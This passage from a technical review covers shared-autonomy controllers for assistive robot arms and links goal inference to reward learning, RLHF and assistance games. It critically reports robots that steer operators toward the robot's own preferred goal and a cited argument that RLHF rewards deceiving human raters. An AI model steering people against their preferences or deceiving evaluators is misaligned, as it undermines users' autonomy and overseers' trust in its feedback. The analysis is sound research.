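The best $\varphi$ is the direction of the sum of arrows pointing towards each object, each with a length equal to that object's probability. After one push at 0°, the sum extends 0.59 + 0.33 × 0.707 = 0.823 towards the cup and 0.33 × 0.707 + 0.08 = 0.313 towards the plate, so it points at arctan(0.313/0.823), or about 21° from the cup towards the bottle.

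A ten-centimetre move in that direction brings the hand 9.3 cm closer to the cup, 9.1 cm closer to the bottle and 3.6 cm closer to the plate. The expected reduction in distance is 8.8 cm, only slightly more than the 8.2 cm from moving straight at the cup. The method helps far more with movements that every goal requires, such as turning the fork towards the plate. These help equally whichever bite the operator wants, so the controller can start them before the first push.

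The 21° is the direction of the controller's own movement. The system adds this movement to the operator's, so if the operator is still pushing at 0° with equal strength, the hand moves at about 10°.

When the likely goals lie in opposite directions, the arrows mostly cancel. If the goals on either side of the hand have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the arrows' sum has a length of only 0.2. Javdani and colleagues' controller follows the slope of the expected cost, so its help here would be sensibly weak.

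Hindsight optimisation optimistically assumes that the goal will soon be known, so the controller never moves just to find it out. If the cup stands behind the bottle, moving to the side would make the operator's next push show which one they want, but hindsight optimisation assigns no value to that information. Javdani and colleagues reply that operators keep steering anyway, which provides the information without an extra movement by the robot. This is a fair reply for joystick control, as long as the operator's ordinary route eventually separates the two goals.

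In principle the method also addresses Trautman's objection, because $C_g$ scores the combined effect of both commands and could include a penalty for hitting a jug. The experiments didn't include this penalty. To compute an answer quickly enough, Javdani and colleagues used a cost based only on distance and assumed that the operator would stop steering and leave the rest to the robot.

### What happened when people used it

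Javdani and colleagues credit an earlier system by Hauser (2013) with helping towards a distribution of goals, using squared distance as the cost. Their framework allows other costs, and they compared it with the alternatives in three user studies.

In the first, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a glass. They were faster with hindsight optimisation than with blending (p = 0.006) and used the joysticks less (p = 0.021). On a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for hindsight optimisation, their average preference was 2.9, which leaned towards blending but, with ten people, wasn't significantly different from neutral. They felt significantly more in control with blending. One participant admitted to being a little faster with hindsight optimisation, but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

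The feeding study used a harder task and produced usable data from 22 able-bodied people. Each participant tried to line up a fork with one of three bites, five times with each of four methods: steering alone, blending, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy. The researchers recorded success, time, joystick movement and the number of switches between control modes.

Hindsight optimisation took 18.5 seconds on average, less time than the blending controller needed to start helping. It also led to more successes than blending or unassisted steering, and eight people never had to switch modes. Blending was no better than unassisted steering on success, time or mode switches. Full autonomy was the fastest, but it chose the bite for people, which some of them resented.

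This time participants ranked hindsight optimisation above blending (p = 0.006), but they didn't rank it significantly higher than steering with no help, even though it saved them time. This may be partly because, when the camera gave the wrong position for a bite, participants could feel the controller repeatedly pulling the fork back to the wrong spot as they tried to correct it.

Javdani and colleagues suggest that the order of the steps explains the change in preference. In the grasping task, people steered the hand near an object themselves, and blending then handled the small rotation at the end. In the feeding task, the rotation came first. People seem more willing to give up control of a tedious movement than of one they can easily make themselves.

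In the third study, the robot had its own job of stamping gift boxes while a person tied ribbons round them, and it had to stay away from whichever box the person was working on. Data came from 26 people. The predict-then-act robot committed to a box once it was 50% confident about which box was the person's, and its hand was within 8 cm of the person's hand for 0.44% of the time. This never happened with hindsight optimisation, because the robot kept adjusting to the person. But the whole task took 65.9 seconds instead of 60.6, because the robot moved more slowly. Participants' ratings depended on whether they had experienced one of these near-collisions, not on the method itself.

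### Tying control to entropy

Genua and colleagues also help towards several goals at once, but they let the overall uncertainty determine how much. They measure it by entropy, which is highest when all goals are equally probable and zero when one is certain. Dividing by the highest possible value puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$
\hat H = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_g b(g)\ln b(g)
$$

The software then plans ten steps ahead. Leaving out a term for rotation, which the experiment didn't use, each step has the cost

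$$
\hat H\,\lVert p-p_h\rVert^2 + (1-\hat H)\sum_g b(g)\,\lVert p-p_g\rVert^2
$$

where $p$ is the position of the hand, $p_h$ is the position the operator is commanding and $p_g$ is the position of goal $g$. High entropy makes the arm follow the operator, and low entropy makes it go to the likely goal.

When no limit is active, setting the derivative to zero gives the optimal position $\hat H p_h + (1-\hat H)\sum_g b(g)\,p_g$, so the controller still blends the operator's position with the average position of the goals, weighted by $b(g)$. Unlike a plain blend, it must also satisfy limits on speed and on distance from obstacles, which keep the combined command out of the jug.

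For an operator who keeps pushing at 0°, the approaches compare like this:

| Pushes at 0° | Probability of the cup | Predict-then-act, threshold 0.9 | Direction of help, hindsight optimisation | Controller's share, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | no help | 45° | 0 |
| 1 | 0.59 | no help | 21° | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.75 | no help | 11° | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.85 | no help | 6° | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.91 | full help towards the cup | 4° | 0.73 |

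Entropy gives a smooth handover, but it ignores where the goals are and what they require. At the start the controller's share is 0, even if every object requires the same turn of the wrist. With longer lists of goals, the controller's share can instead be too high. If two of six goals have a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.39, so the controller gets 61% of the weight and pulls towards the midpoint between them, where there may be nothing to grasp. The trained network in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* can avoid this because it receives all the probabilities, and Genua and colleagues list a similar approach as future work.

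Their 20 participants picked up three items in a set order with each of three controllers. One competing controller weighted its help by the distance to every item. The other left the steering to the operator until the hand was near the item, then took over. The averages per item were:

| | Entropy | Takeover near the item | Weighting by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4.4 s | 11.2 s | 24.7 s |
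| Path of the hand | 0.47 m | 0.84 m | 2.37 m |
| Joystick input | 19.7 | 49.8 | 108.1 |

All these differences were significant. The takeover controller must be given the target in advance, but it still did worse than the entropy controller because it used that information late. Its average share of control was 0.23, compared with 0.68 for the entropy controller. This is good evidence for helping early, but it doesn't show that entropy is the right measure, because no condition used the same belief with a different measure, such as the probability of the leading goal. Gaze may also account for much of the system's speed, and the researchers haven't yet tested the system without it.

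People rated the entropy controller and the takeover controller about equally on every question, including workload and whether the robot understood their intentions. Saving seven seconds per item had no measurable effect on these ratings.

### When to ask

Closing the gripper on the cup doesn't help an operator who wants the bottle. Before a step that helps with only one goal, the controller has to commit to a goal, leave the step to the operator, or ask which object the operator wants.

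Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, examined this choice in LookOut, a program that read a person's incoming email and offered to open their calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the person wanted to schedule something, then compared the expected benefits and drawbacks of doing nothing, asking, or going ahead. When it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week, much like moving the hand towards several objects at once.

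The rule for the robot arm follows from expected value. Suppose right help is worth 1 to the operator, wrong help costs 4, and a question costs 0.1 and always gets a correct answer. If the leading goal has probability $p$, then

$$
\text{act: } p - 4(1-p) = 5p-4, \qquad \text{ask: } 1-0.1 = 0.9
$$

Acting is better only if $5p - 4 > 0.9$, so the controller should ask whenever the leading goal is below 0.98. In general, if right help is worth $B$, wrong help costs $L$ and a question costs $c$, the threshold is

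$$
p^* = 1 - \frac{c}{B+L}
$$

If the controller couldn't ask, it would compare acting with doing nothing, which is worth 0, and the threshold would be 0.8. Being able to ask a question with a small penalty should therefore raise the probability it requires before acting on its own guess. After four pushes at 0°, the cup has a probability of 0.91, so the controller asks. The probability passes 0.98 after seven such pushes.

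The controller could also wait for more joystick inputs. Acting at a probability of 0.995 is worth 0.975, so waiting for that level is better than asking immediately if the delay reduces that value by less than 0.075. Getting there from 0.91 takes about seven more inputs on average, assuming the operator does want the cup, so waiting is better only if each input reduces the value by no more than about 0.01. For someone who finds the joystick tiring, asking is probably better.

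The penalty for wrong help changes during the task, and the threshold should change with it. A slight nudge in the wrong direction is easy to correct. If its penalty is 0.5 instead of 4, the threshold for acting falls to about 0.93, and without the option to ask, a nudge would be worthwhile at any probability above one third. If a mistake would tip over a full cup, with a penalty of 19, the threshold rises to 0.995. This suggests that a controller should help freely while the hand is travelling and ask before it closes the gripper. A stop button also lowers the penalty for wrong help if the operator can reach it in time.

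All of this assumes that a goal assigned a probability of 0.98 is right 98% of the time. The overconfident controller with β = 5 assigns 99.6% to a goal that is right only 90% of the time, so it calculates an expected value of 0.98 and acts without asking. The actual average is 5 × 0.9 − 4 = 0.5, compared with 0.9 for asking. Underconfidence does less harm, because each needless question lowers the value by at most 0.1.

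A threshold this high is also hard to check. A designer would need about 150 separate runs without a mistake to establish with 95% confidence that a controller is wrong less than 2% of the time when it acts. Those runs would have to include operators with unlisted goals.

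## When the controller's help changes the operator's inputs

Once the controller starts to help, the operator's inputs depend on the help as well as on the goal. Suppose the operator wants the bottle at 45°, but the first push slips to 0°. The cup now has a probability of 0.59, so the controller moves the arm towards it. The operator corrects with pushes at 45°, but the arm still heads roughly towards the cup. After a while the operator may push less firmly, let go of the joystick to see what happens, or decide that the cup will do. The controller can then treat any of these as confirmation that the operator wanted the cup all along.

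Three mistakes can produce this loop, and correcting one doesn't correct the others. The controller may count its own motion as evidence from the operator, treat an idle joystick as agreement, or assume that operators don't adapt to its help.

### Counting the controller's own motion

Suppose the controller supplies 70% of the arm's movement and aims at the most likely goal. When the operator pushes at 45° and the controller pulls at 0°, the arm moves at 13°. If the controller infers the goal from the arm's motion, it treats this as an input at 13°, which favours the cup over the bottle by 1.3 to 1. Every correct push then makes the wrong goal more probable:

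| Pushes at the bottle after the slip | Cup, inferred from the arm's motion | Cup, inferred from the operator's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.09 |

Javdani and colleagues avoid this by using only the operator's inputs. Ortega and Braun (2010) explain in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* why that update is correct and not just convenient. They imagine a statistician who observes a number from an unknown source, updates her model, and uses the model to generate a second number. She would not treat the second number as data about the source, because it came from her own model. But if she gives the second number to the source and gets a third one back, the third is data about the source, and she has to interpret it taking into account the number she gave.

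For the robot arm, the operator is the source and the controller's movements are the generated numbers. The update is

$$
b_t(g) \propto P(u_t \mid g, h_{t-1}, a_t)\; b_{t-1}(g)
$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is everything that has happened so far and $a_t$ is the controller's latest movement. The movement is an intervention, meaning that the controller set it, so the update contains no likelihood for it. It still appears as a condition, because the operator may react to it.

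A controller that treated its own movements as ordinary data would also multiply by $P(a_t \mid g)$, the probability that a controller helping with goal $g$ would move that way. Suppose the operator does nothing while, at each step, the controller picks a goal at random according to its current belief and moves towards it. Starting from probabilities of 0.59 for the cup, 0.33 for the bottle and 0.08 for the plate, it would end up certain of the cup in 59% of runs, the bottle in 33% and the plate in 8%, without having received any information. If it always moved towards the most probable goal, it would end up certain of the cup every time.

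The full method, the Bayesian control rule, combines the correct update with this random choice of action. The random choice would make the arm jerk between objects on a table, so a designer would probably keep the update but choose movements by expected cost, as in hindsight optimisation.

Ortega and Braun (2010), in *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule*, prove that the rule eventually acts as if it had been given the true hypothesis, provided that the list of hypotheses is finite and two conditions hold. One condition, consistency, requires that if a hypothesis remains indistinguishable from the true one while the controller acts on the true one, both must eventually lead to the same actions. This condition is needed because the controller's own behaviour can remove the evidence that would distinguish two hypotheses. For example, if the cup stands behind the bottle and the controller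 keeps the hand on the line through both, the operator's pushes are the same for either goal, yet the controller must eventually grasp one of them.

The other condition is boundedness, which requires the accumulated evidence to stay, with high probability, within a fixed distance of its expected value however long the process runs. The joystick example doesn't meet a strict reading of this condition. After 100 pushes from an operator who wants the cup, the log-odds of the cup over the bottle average 41 with a standard deviation of about 9, and after 10,000 pushes the standard deviation is about 87. This theorem therefore doesn't cover the example, although the belief still converges on the cup because the average grows much faster than the standard deviation.

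### Helping only in rotation

A designer can also limit the help to movements that the controller doesn't use for inference. In *TASC*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2025) infer the goal from how the operator moves the robot's hand through space, and the controller only turns the hand. Because the controller never moves the hand towards the predicted object, its help can't be counted as the operator's input. A vision-language model supplies the candidate goals by listing plausible uses of the objects in view, such as hitting a nail with a hammer.

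Ten novices used a joystick to do three tasks with a real robot arm. They put a tube into a mug in 90% of attempts with TASC, which helped only with rotation, and in 60% both when steering alone and when using a Bayesian controller that helped with position and rotation. But the Bayesian controller had no information about how a tube fits into a mug, so the difference doesn't show that helping only with rotation was better. Opening a drawer is a fairer comparison because it didn't require such information. Everyone succeeded with both controllers, taking an average of 41.5 seconds with TASC and 35.3 seconds with the Bayesian controller. The times varied too much to be sure of the difference, but TASC could plausibly be slower because the operator has to move the arm into position without help.

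The separation is also incomplete, because an operator who sees the hand turn to fit the cup may change direction in response, and that change affects the inputs the controller uses.

### Treating silence as agreement

Operators often stop pushing once the arm is going the right way, so an idle joystick can be evidence of their goal. Suppose operators leave the joystick alone in 60% of one-second intervals when the arm is heading for the right object, and in 30% when it is heading for the wrong one. One idle second then favours the arm's current target by 2 to 1. Four idle seconds would favour it by 16 to 1 if they were independent, but seconds within a single pause are not. If this operator is tired and rests equally often in both cases, the true ratio is 1 to 1, however long the joystick is idle.

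A pause in input can also change what the controller does without changing its belief about the goal. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, the robot takes full control whenever the operator releases the joystick, however confident it is in the goal it has inferred. This lets people hand over control once they see that the robot has inferred the right goal. However, if an operator pushed once at 0° and then paused to look at the table, the arm would start moving toward the cup by itself, even though the robot gave the cup a probability of only 0.59.

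The controller can instead move its belief back towards equal probabilities for all goals when no input arrives, as Gopinath and Argall (2020) propose in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*. They argue that people with motor impairments often stop because of fatigue or to change control mode, so old evidence shouldn't keep its full weight. In 500 simulated trials, the method identified the right goal 87.5% of the time, against 87.4% for an ordinary recursive filter. These figures exclude idle periods, so they don't test how the method performs when input stops.

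The switch step that tracks changes of plan has the same effect if every switch is equally likely. But people who rest then lose help they may have wanted. The controller could instead hold its belief steady during a pause, as Javdani and colleagues do, and continue only with movements that are easy to undo, which seems a reasonable compromise.

### Operators who adapt

A controller that uses only the operator's inputs can still infer the wrong goal if its help has changed those inputs. Aronson and Admoni's participants watched the wrong cup because the arm was about to hit it, so their gaze reflected the robot's error more than their goal.

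A similar problem arises when operators compensate for the controller's pull. If the controller pulls at 0° and the operator pushes with equal strength, the operator has to push at 90° to make the arm head for the bottle at 45°. An input model fitted to unassisted steering treats that push as 1.8-to-1 evidence for the plate over the bottle. Ortega and Braun's update can correct this because it makes the probability of an input depend on the controller's latest movement. The designer needs recordings of assisted steering to estimate that probability.

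Operators may also abandon their own goal for the one the robot seems to be pursuing. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) models this with adaptability, the probability that the operator switches to the robot's apparent goal at each step instead of keeping their own. The operator's adaptability is unknown, so the controller maintains a joint belief over adaptability and goal.

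Suppose the controller assigns probability 1 to the operator wanting the bottle, and equal probabilities to adaptabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. It moves the arm clearly towards the cup. Its average estimate of adaptability falls from 0.5 to 0.22 if the operator's next four pushes are all at 45°, and rises to 0.68 if they are all at 0°. In the second case, the controller can infer that the operator has probably accepted the cup, without concluding that they wanted it from the start.

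Nikolaidis and colleagues use the estimate to decide how long the robot should disagree with the person. The robot has its own information about which goal is better, perhaps because one bottle is too heavy to lift safely. It keeps pursuing that goal if the person seems adaptable and switches to the person's goal if they don't. In the experiment, the better bottle was worth 11 points, the other was worth 10, and each step of disagreement subtracted up to 0.32 points. Ignoring discounting, the robot could disagree for three steps and still gain if the person then switched to the better bottle.

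Each of the experiment's 51 participants chose which of two bottles to clear first. The researchers then designated the other bottle as the better one. With the adaptive robot, 12 of 16 people steered to the designated bottle in at least one of their three trials, compared with 2 of 17 when the robot followed the person's goal. People trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than one that always went to the designated bottle. Its trust ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the robot that followed the person's goal, but with groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

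The comparison with the robot that always went to the designated bottle has a flaw. The researchers told participants in the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but the description of the procedure includes no such warning for the group whose robot ignored them. If that group wasn't warned, this may account for some of its distrust.

The model assumes that operators either keep their own goal or adopt the robot's. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, 2017) also considers people who adapt in other ways, which would include compensating for the robot's pull.

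### Making the next input more informative

Since the help affects the operator's inputs, a designer can choose help that makes those inputs easier to interpret. Suppose two objects stand 10 cm apart and the hand is 57 cm away, so the directions to them differ by 10°. With β = 2, the controller needs about 140 inputs on average to reach odds of 19 to 1. If it first moves the hand straight towards their midpoint, stopping 20 cm away, the angle grows to 28° and about 18 inputs are enough. This movement is useful for reaching either object, so the operator loses very little.

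Gopinath and Argall instead have the controller choose the control mode, which determines the movements the operator can make. Suppose the joystick has one mode for 0° and 180° and another for 90° and 270°, and the cup and the bottle are equally likely to be the operator's goal. In the first mode, people push at 0° 98% of the time if they want the cup and 94% if they want the bottle, so reaching 19-to-1 odds for the cup would take about 160 pushes. In the second mode, people who want the bottle push at 90° 94% of the time, while the input model predicts an even split between 90° and 270° for people who want the cup, so four pushes are enough to reach the same odds.

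Their software does this by simulating movement along each axis and scoring the resulting belief about the goal. The score is higher when one goal stands out and when the goals' probabilities are far apart. Eight people tried the system on a real arm with a joystick and with a head array, a headrest containing three switches. They pressed a button when they wanted the software to choose the mode, and could switch out of that mode at any time.

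With the head array, the feature significantly reduced button presses. With the joystick, people made fewer manual switches, but presses of the request button offset the reduction. Completion times didn't differ. People succeeded in 92.5% of trials with the feature and 97.9% without it, but there were only 14 failures in total. The controller's average share of the movement was 0.27 with the feature and 0.25 without, so if the software identified goals earlier, it gave little extra help as a result.

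The joystick example suggests one reason. Someone who wants the cup has nothing useful to do in the second mode, and the predicted even split of pushes applies only if they push anyway. A real operator might switch out of the mode instead, and some participants did so without giving any commands. That choice is probably informative, so an input model could include it.

### Showing the operator what the controller has inferred

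Operators can correct a wrong belief sooner if they can see it. The review *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0* warns that people may lose track of the situation when automation does much of a task without communicating its actions. *Legible Shared Autonomy* makes the arm's motion do the communicating. For each possible movement $a$, the software calculates

$$
L(a) = \ln P(a \mid x, g^*) - \max_{g \ne g^*} \ln P(a \mid x, g)
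$$

where $g^*$ is the most likely goal and $P$ is the input model. This is the log-odds that the movement would add for $g^*$ over its closest rival if the operator had made it. The software then picks the movement with the best combination of this score and progress towards the goal.

If the cup is the leading goal, moving straight at it scores 0.59 against the bottle. Moving at 315° scores 1.41 but brings the arm only 71% as far toward the cup. The arm therefore swings out on the side away from the bottle, as an operator would push to make the goal clear.

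In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two targets that lay in almost the same direction. The software paused halfway and asked them which target the robot had inferred. They answered correctly in 54% of trials with direct assistance, which is close to chance, and in 96% with a moderate weight on legibility. Some found the strongest setting too assertive. Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible motion reduced their joystick input by 27% and raised their rating of how intuitive the robot was from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10, but it also lengthened the average trial from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

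An operator's failure to object is also almost worthless as evidence if they can't tell where the arm is going. Letting go of the controls means more when they can tell, because an operator who wants something else then has a reason to push back. But the study didn't test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong, and the paper acknowledges that strong, legible assistance could make a wrong belief harder to ignore. An operator might correct it immediately, or might give way sooner because the robot appears so confident.

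### When drawing out a goal becomes steering

A robot that acts to reveal a person's goal can change that goal. Nikolaidis and colleagues acknowledge that their robot guides people "sometimes against the human's own preference". The influence can also be accidental. In their simulations, even users with an adaptability of zero sometimes ended up at the robot's preferred goal. These users began with forward movements that suited both goals, and by the time the software inferred that they would not adapt, the arm was already close to the robot's choice.

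The same concern applies to milder methods. A control mode that distinguishes the cup from the bottle may do so by making one of them harder to reach, and the Yale kitchen robot got informative actions from people by taking the actions useful for many goals itself. A small inconvenience may change a weak preference. This may have happened with the two bottles, which stood symmetrically on the table, so people had little reason to insist on either.

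One reply is that all assistance has some influence, and that an operator who wants a bottle too heavy for the arm is better off with a robot that resists. This is reasonable when the robot has good information. But in the experiment, the other bottle was better only because the researchers had assigned it a higher score, so the results show that a robot can influence people's choices but don't show that this benefits them.

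Steering is also hard to detect from a controller's accuracy. If the robot predicts the cup and the operator gives way and grasps it, the prediction counts as correct. The next input model, if trained on recordings labelled by the object finally grasped, would then learn that people who want the cup begin by pushing at 45°. (Influence from systems that learn preferences over longer periods can be hard to detect for the same reason.) A designer can check for steering as Nikolaidis and colleagues did, by asking people for their choice before the arm moves and comparing how many change it with different controllers.

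The safest ways to draw out an operator's goal, such as moving towards the midpoint between two objects, leave every candidate about as easy to reach as before. Gopinath and Argall's request button also helps, because the operator decides when the controller may interfere. When the robot has a reason to prefer one goal, it can try to show the operator why. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that chooses between actions that reveal its capabilities and the best action given what the person currently knows. An arm could lift the heavy bottle slightly and let the operator see it slip, then leave the choice to them.

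## The same inference in AI systems that learn preferences

So far the controller has chosen from a list of goals, such as the cup, the bottle and the plate. Preferences are usually harder to list. An operator carrying a full cup across the table may want a short route but accept a longer one to keep the cup away from a laptop. AI researchers represent such preferences with a reward function, which they can infer from behaviour with the same update they use to infer a goal.

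### From goals to reward functions

In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the designer writes the reward function with unknown parameters $\theta$ and gives a prior probability to each possible value of $\theta$. If $D$ is the set of recorded inputs, the posterior is

$$
P(\theta \mid D) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i} \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_\theta(x_i,u_i)\big)}{\sum_{u'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_\theta(x_i,u')\big)}
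$$

Here $Q_\theta(x,u)$ is the value of giving input $u$ in state $x$ and acting well afterwards, if the parameters are $\theta$. This is the controller's update with $\theta$ in place of the goal $g$. If $\theta$ only specifies which of the three objects is the goal, the calculation is identical. The Boltzmann model is still standard in this field. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it and assumes that actions are independent once their values are known. It would therefore also overcount the evidence from a habit or a held push.

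Suppose the straight route passes over the laptop and the route around it is 20 cm longer. Each 10 cm of travel carries a penalty of 1 point, and passing over the laptop carries a penalty of $w$ points, where $w$ is unknown but is 0, 2 or 4. With β = 1, the operator goes around with probability 0.12 if $w$ is 0, 0.50 if it is 2, and 0.88 if it is 4. If the three values of $w$ are equally likely at first, one trip around the laptop changes their probabilities to 0.08, 0.33 and 0.59, and three such trips change them to 0.002, 0.15 and 0.84.

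If the robot then has to carry a cup by itself, with no further chance to learn, it should act on the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) credits this result to Ramachandran and Amir (2007). After one observed trip, the average $w$ is 3.0, so the robot should accept a detour of up to 30 cm, rather than the 40 cm that the most probable value, 4, would justify.

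Three values of $w$ are easy to enumerate, but a reward function with twenty continuous parameters has far too many possible settings. The usual solution is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability. In a common version, the software proposes a small change to the current reward function and compares the two posteriors. It always accepts a more probable function, and accepts a less probable one with a probability equal to the new posterior divided by the current one. After one trip round the laptop, it would always accept a move from $w$ = 2 to $w$ = 4, and would accept a move from 2 to 0 about 24% of the time. The denominator of Bayes' rule cancels in this ratio, as it does in the log-odds.

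But the software has to solve a planning problem for every reward function it considers, because it needs $Q_\theta$. According to *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), researchers therefore typically used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning only for small problems, often with a few hand-made features. The paper's method scales to control from images by learning from preferences between demonstrations. This takes less computation because the software only has to score the two demonstrations being compared.

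### Learning from comparisons

Someone who compares two answers from a language model is choosing between two options, much as an operator chooses between directions. If the answers have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the Boltzmann model gives

$$
P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{\beta r_A}}{e^{\beta r_A}+e^{\beta r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta (r_A-r_B)}}
$$

With β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. The probability of choosing answer A over answer B is 50% if their rewards are equal, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1 and 88% if it is higher by 2. The log-odds of choosing A equal the difference in reward, so if 73 of 100 people choose A, the best estimate of the difference is ln(73/27), or about 1.

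*On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) notes that the reward models used to align language models with human feedback have this structure. A reward model is a neural network that gives each answer a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit the reward model to people's recorded comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. They don't normally need a separate β, because the network can scale its scores to the same effect.

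The paper applies the model in the opposite direction, to infer a language model's priorities from its choices between simulated ways of running an emergency department. Earlier studies had found that language models' choices depend on which option comes first, so the researchers added a term for presentation order. If that term adds 0.5 to the first option's value, the first of two equally good options wins 62% of the time. Without the term, the fit would attribute those extra wins to quality. The term serves the same purpose as a separate slip model for an operator whose joystick errors all go one way.

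### Many people in advance or one person live

RLHF usually fits one reward function to comparisons from many people before the language model is deployed, whereas the joystick controller infers one person's goal while that person is steering. The difference matters when people disagree. Suppose 60% of people always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a long one. Fitted to the pooled comparisons, the reward for the short answer is higher by ln(60/40), or 0.41, which is also the result for a single person with a weak preference and a lot of noise. A language model trained only to maximise this reward would give everyone the short answer, including the 40% who always prefer a long one.

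The controller also keeps a probability for every candidate goal, whereas an ordinary reward model outputs a single score. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that RLHF does not encourage an assistant to stay uncertain about what a user wants. It discourages clarifying questions because it rewards answers that people rate highly one turn at a time. They add that people giving feedback can be fooled into approving unhelpful behaviour, which rewards deception.

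Some newer systems do adapt to one user. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), the researchers continued to train small language models during interactions with a user. The adapted model's win rate started at parity and passed 85% after 50 interactions and 95% after 200. In another test, a model learned three preferences in succession over 1,500 interactions and kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones. This was the right behaviour because the preferences complemented each other, but if a user had changed their mind, it would be the same fault as giving old pushes full weight. The researchers defined the preferences themselves, and real users may be less consistent.

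*Where and What* (2026) keeps closer to the controller's method. Its system recommends items in conversation by inverting a model of how a user decides, following Baker and colleagues' work on inverse planning. Its equations include a term for preferences that change between turns, which corresponds to the switch step. In practice, the system gives the language model the conversation history and relies on the model to account for any change, rather than calculating that term explicitly.

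### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person and the machine as players in one game who receive the same reward, $R(x, u, a; \theta)$. The reward depends on the state $x$, the person's action $u$, the machine's action $a$ and the parameters $\theta$. Only the person knows $\theta$. The machine starts with a prior over $\theta$ and learns about it from what the person does. Researchers now call this an assistance game.

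The definition corrects two faults in the simpler plan of inferring someone's reward function and giving it to a robot. First, the robot would adopt the person's desires as its own. A robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they want coffee, but it should fetch it for them, not want some for itself. Second, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act as they would if nobody were learning from them, whereas in an assistance game the person has a reason to teach. Javdani and colleagues similarly model operators as if no help were coming.

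Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example about office supplies. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so someone working alone would make two staples. But the robot would then infer that the person prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 0.02 less than two staples, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

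In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 0.446 and 0.554. Someone working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. An operator who pushes at 315° to distinguish the cup from the bottle similarly gives up some direct progress to show which object they want. But a controller that assumes ordinary steering can misinterpret this push. If there were also a spoon at 315°, the controller would treat the push as 1.8-to-1 evidence for the spoon over the cup.

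The researchers tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to move on its own. When the person went straight to the best spot and stayed there, the robot learned where that spot was and little else. When the person chose a path to teach the robot, they visited other valuable areas too, and the robot performed significantly better afterwards. The robot did best when it assumed the person had an intermediate level of rationality, β. At β = 0, the demonstration gives the robot no information. At a very high β, many different reward functions predict the same perfect path, so the person has few ways to show which one is right.

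They also proved that, as with the joystick controller, the best strategies need only the current state and the machine's belief about $\theta$, not the whole history. The game is still hard to solve because the calculation must cover every way the person could plan to respond to each value of $\theta$. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the person knows $\theta$ to reduce this work by an exponential factor. Its method also allows for people who don't act perfectly.

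The best joint strategy depends on the two players agreeing on it beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic, so a practical assistant needs a model of what people actually do.

### Building houses with an assistant

Most earlier assistance games had about ten possible reward functions or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues include some early work on shared autonomy in this group. Their own game has more than $10^{400}$ possible reward functions. In it, a person builds a house in a version of Minecraft while an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. A correct placement or removal earns 1 point, and a wrong one loses 1 point.

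There are too many possible houses to store a probability for each one. The AssistanceZero method instead uses a neural network that gives separate probabilities for the block types at each position, about 11,000 numbers in all. Placing a block that is correct with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $2p-1$, so the assistant gains on average from any placement that is more likely right than wrong. The assistant can do some work with little certainty about the plan, such as digging out a foundation once the person has marked its outline.

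The same network also predicts the person's next action. AssistanceZero uses both predictions in a tree search, which simulates possible sequences of moves and chooses a promising one. Separating prediction from action seems to be important. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that has to learn both prediction and action from the reward alone. Early in training, most of the PPO assistant's placements were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best version of PPO completed only 7% of the house, while AssistanceZero completed 27%.

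To train an assistant this way, the researchers needed a simulated builder. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared several models with the recordings. Lower prediction error is better:

| Model of the builder | Prediction error when building alone | House complete after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
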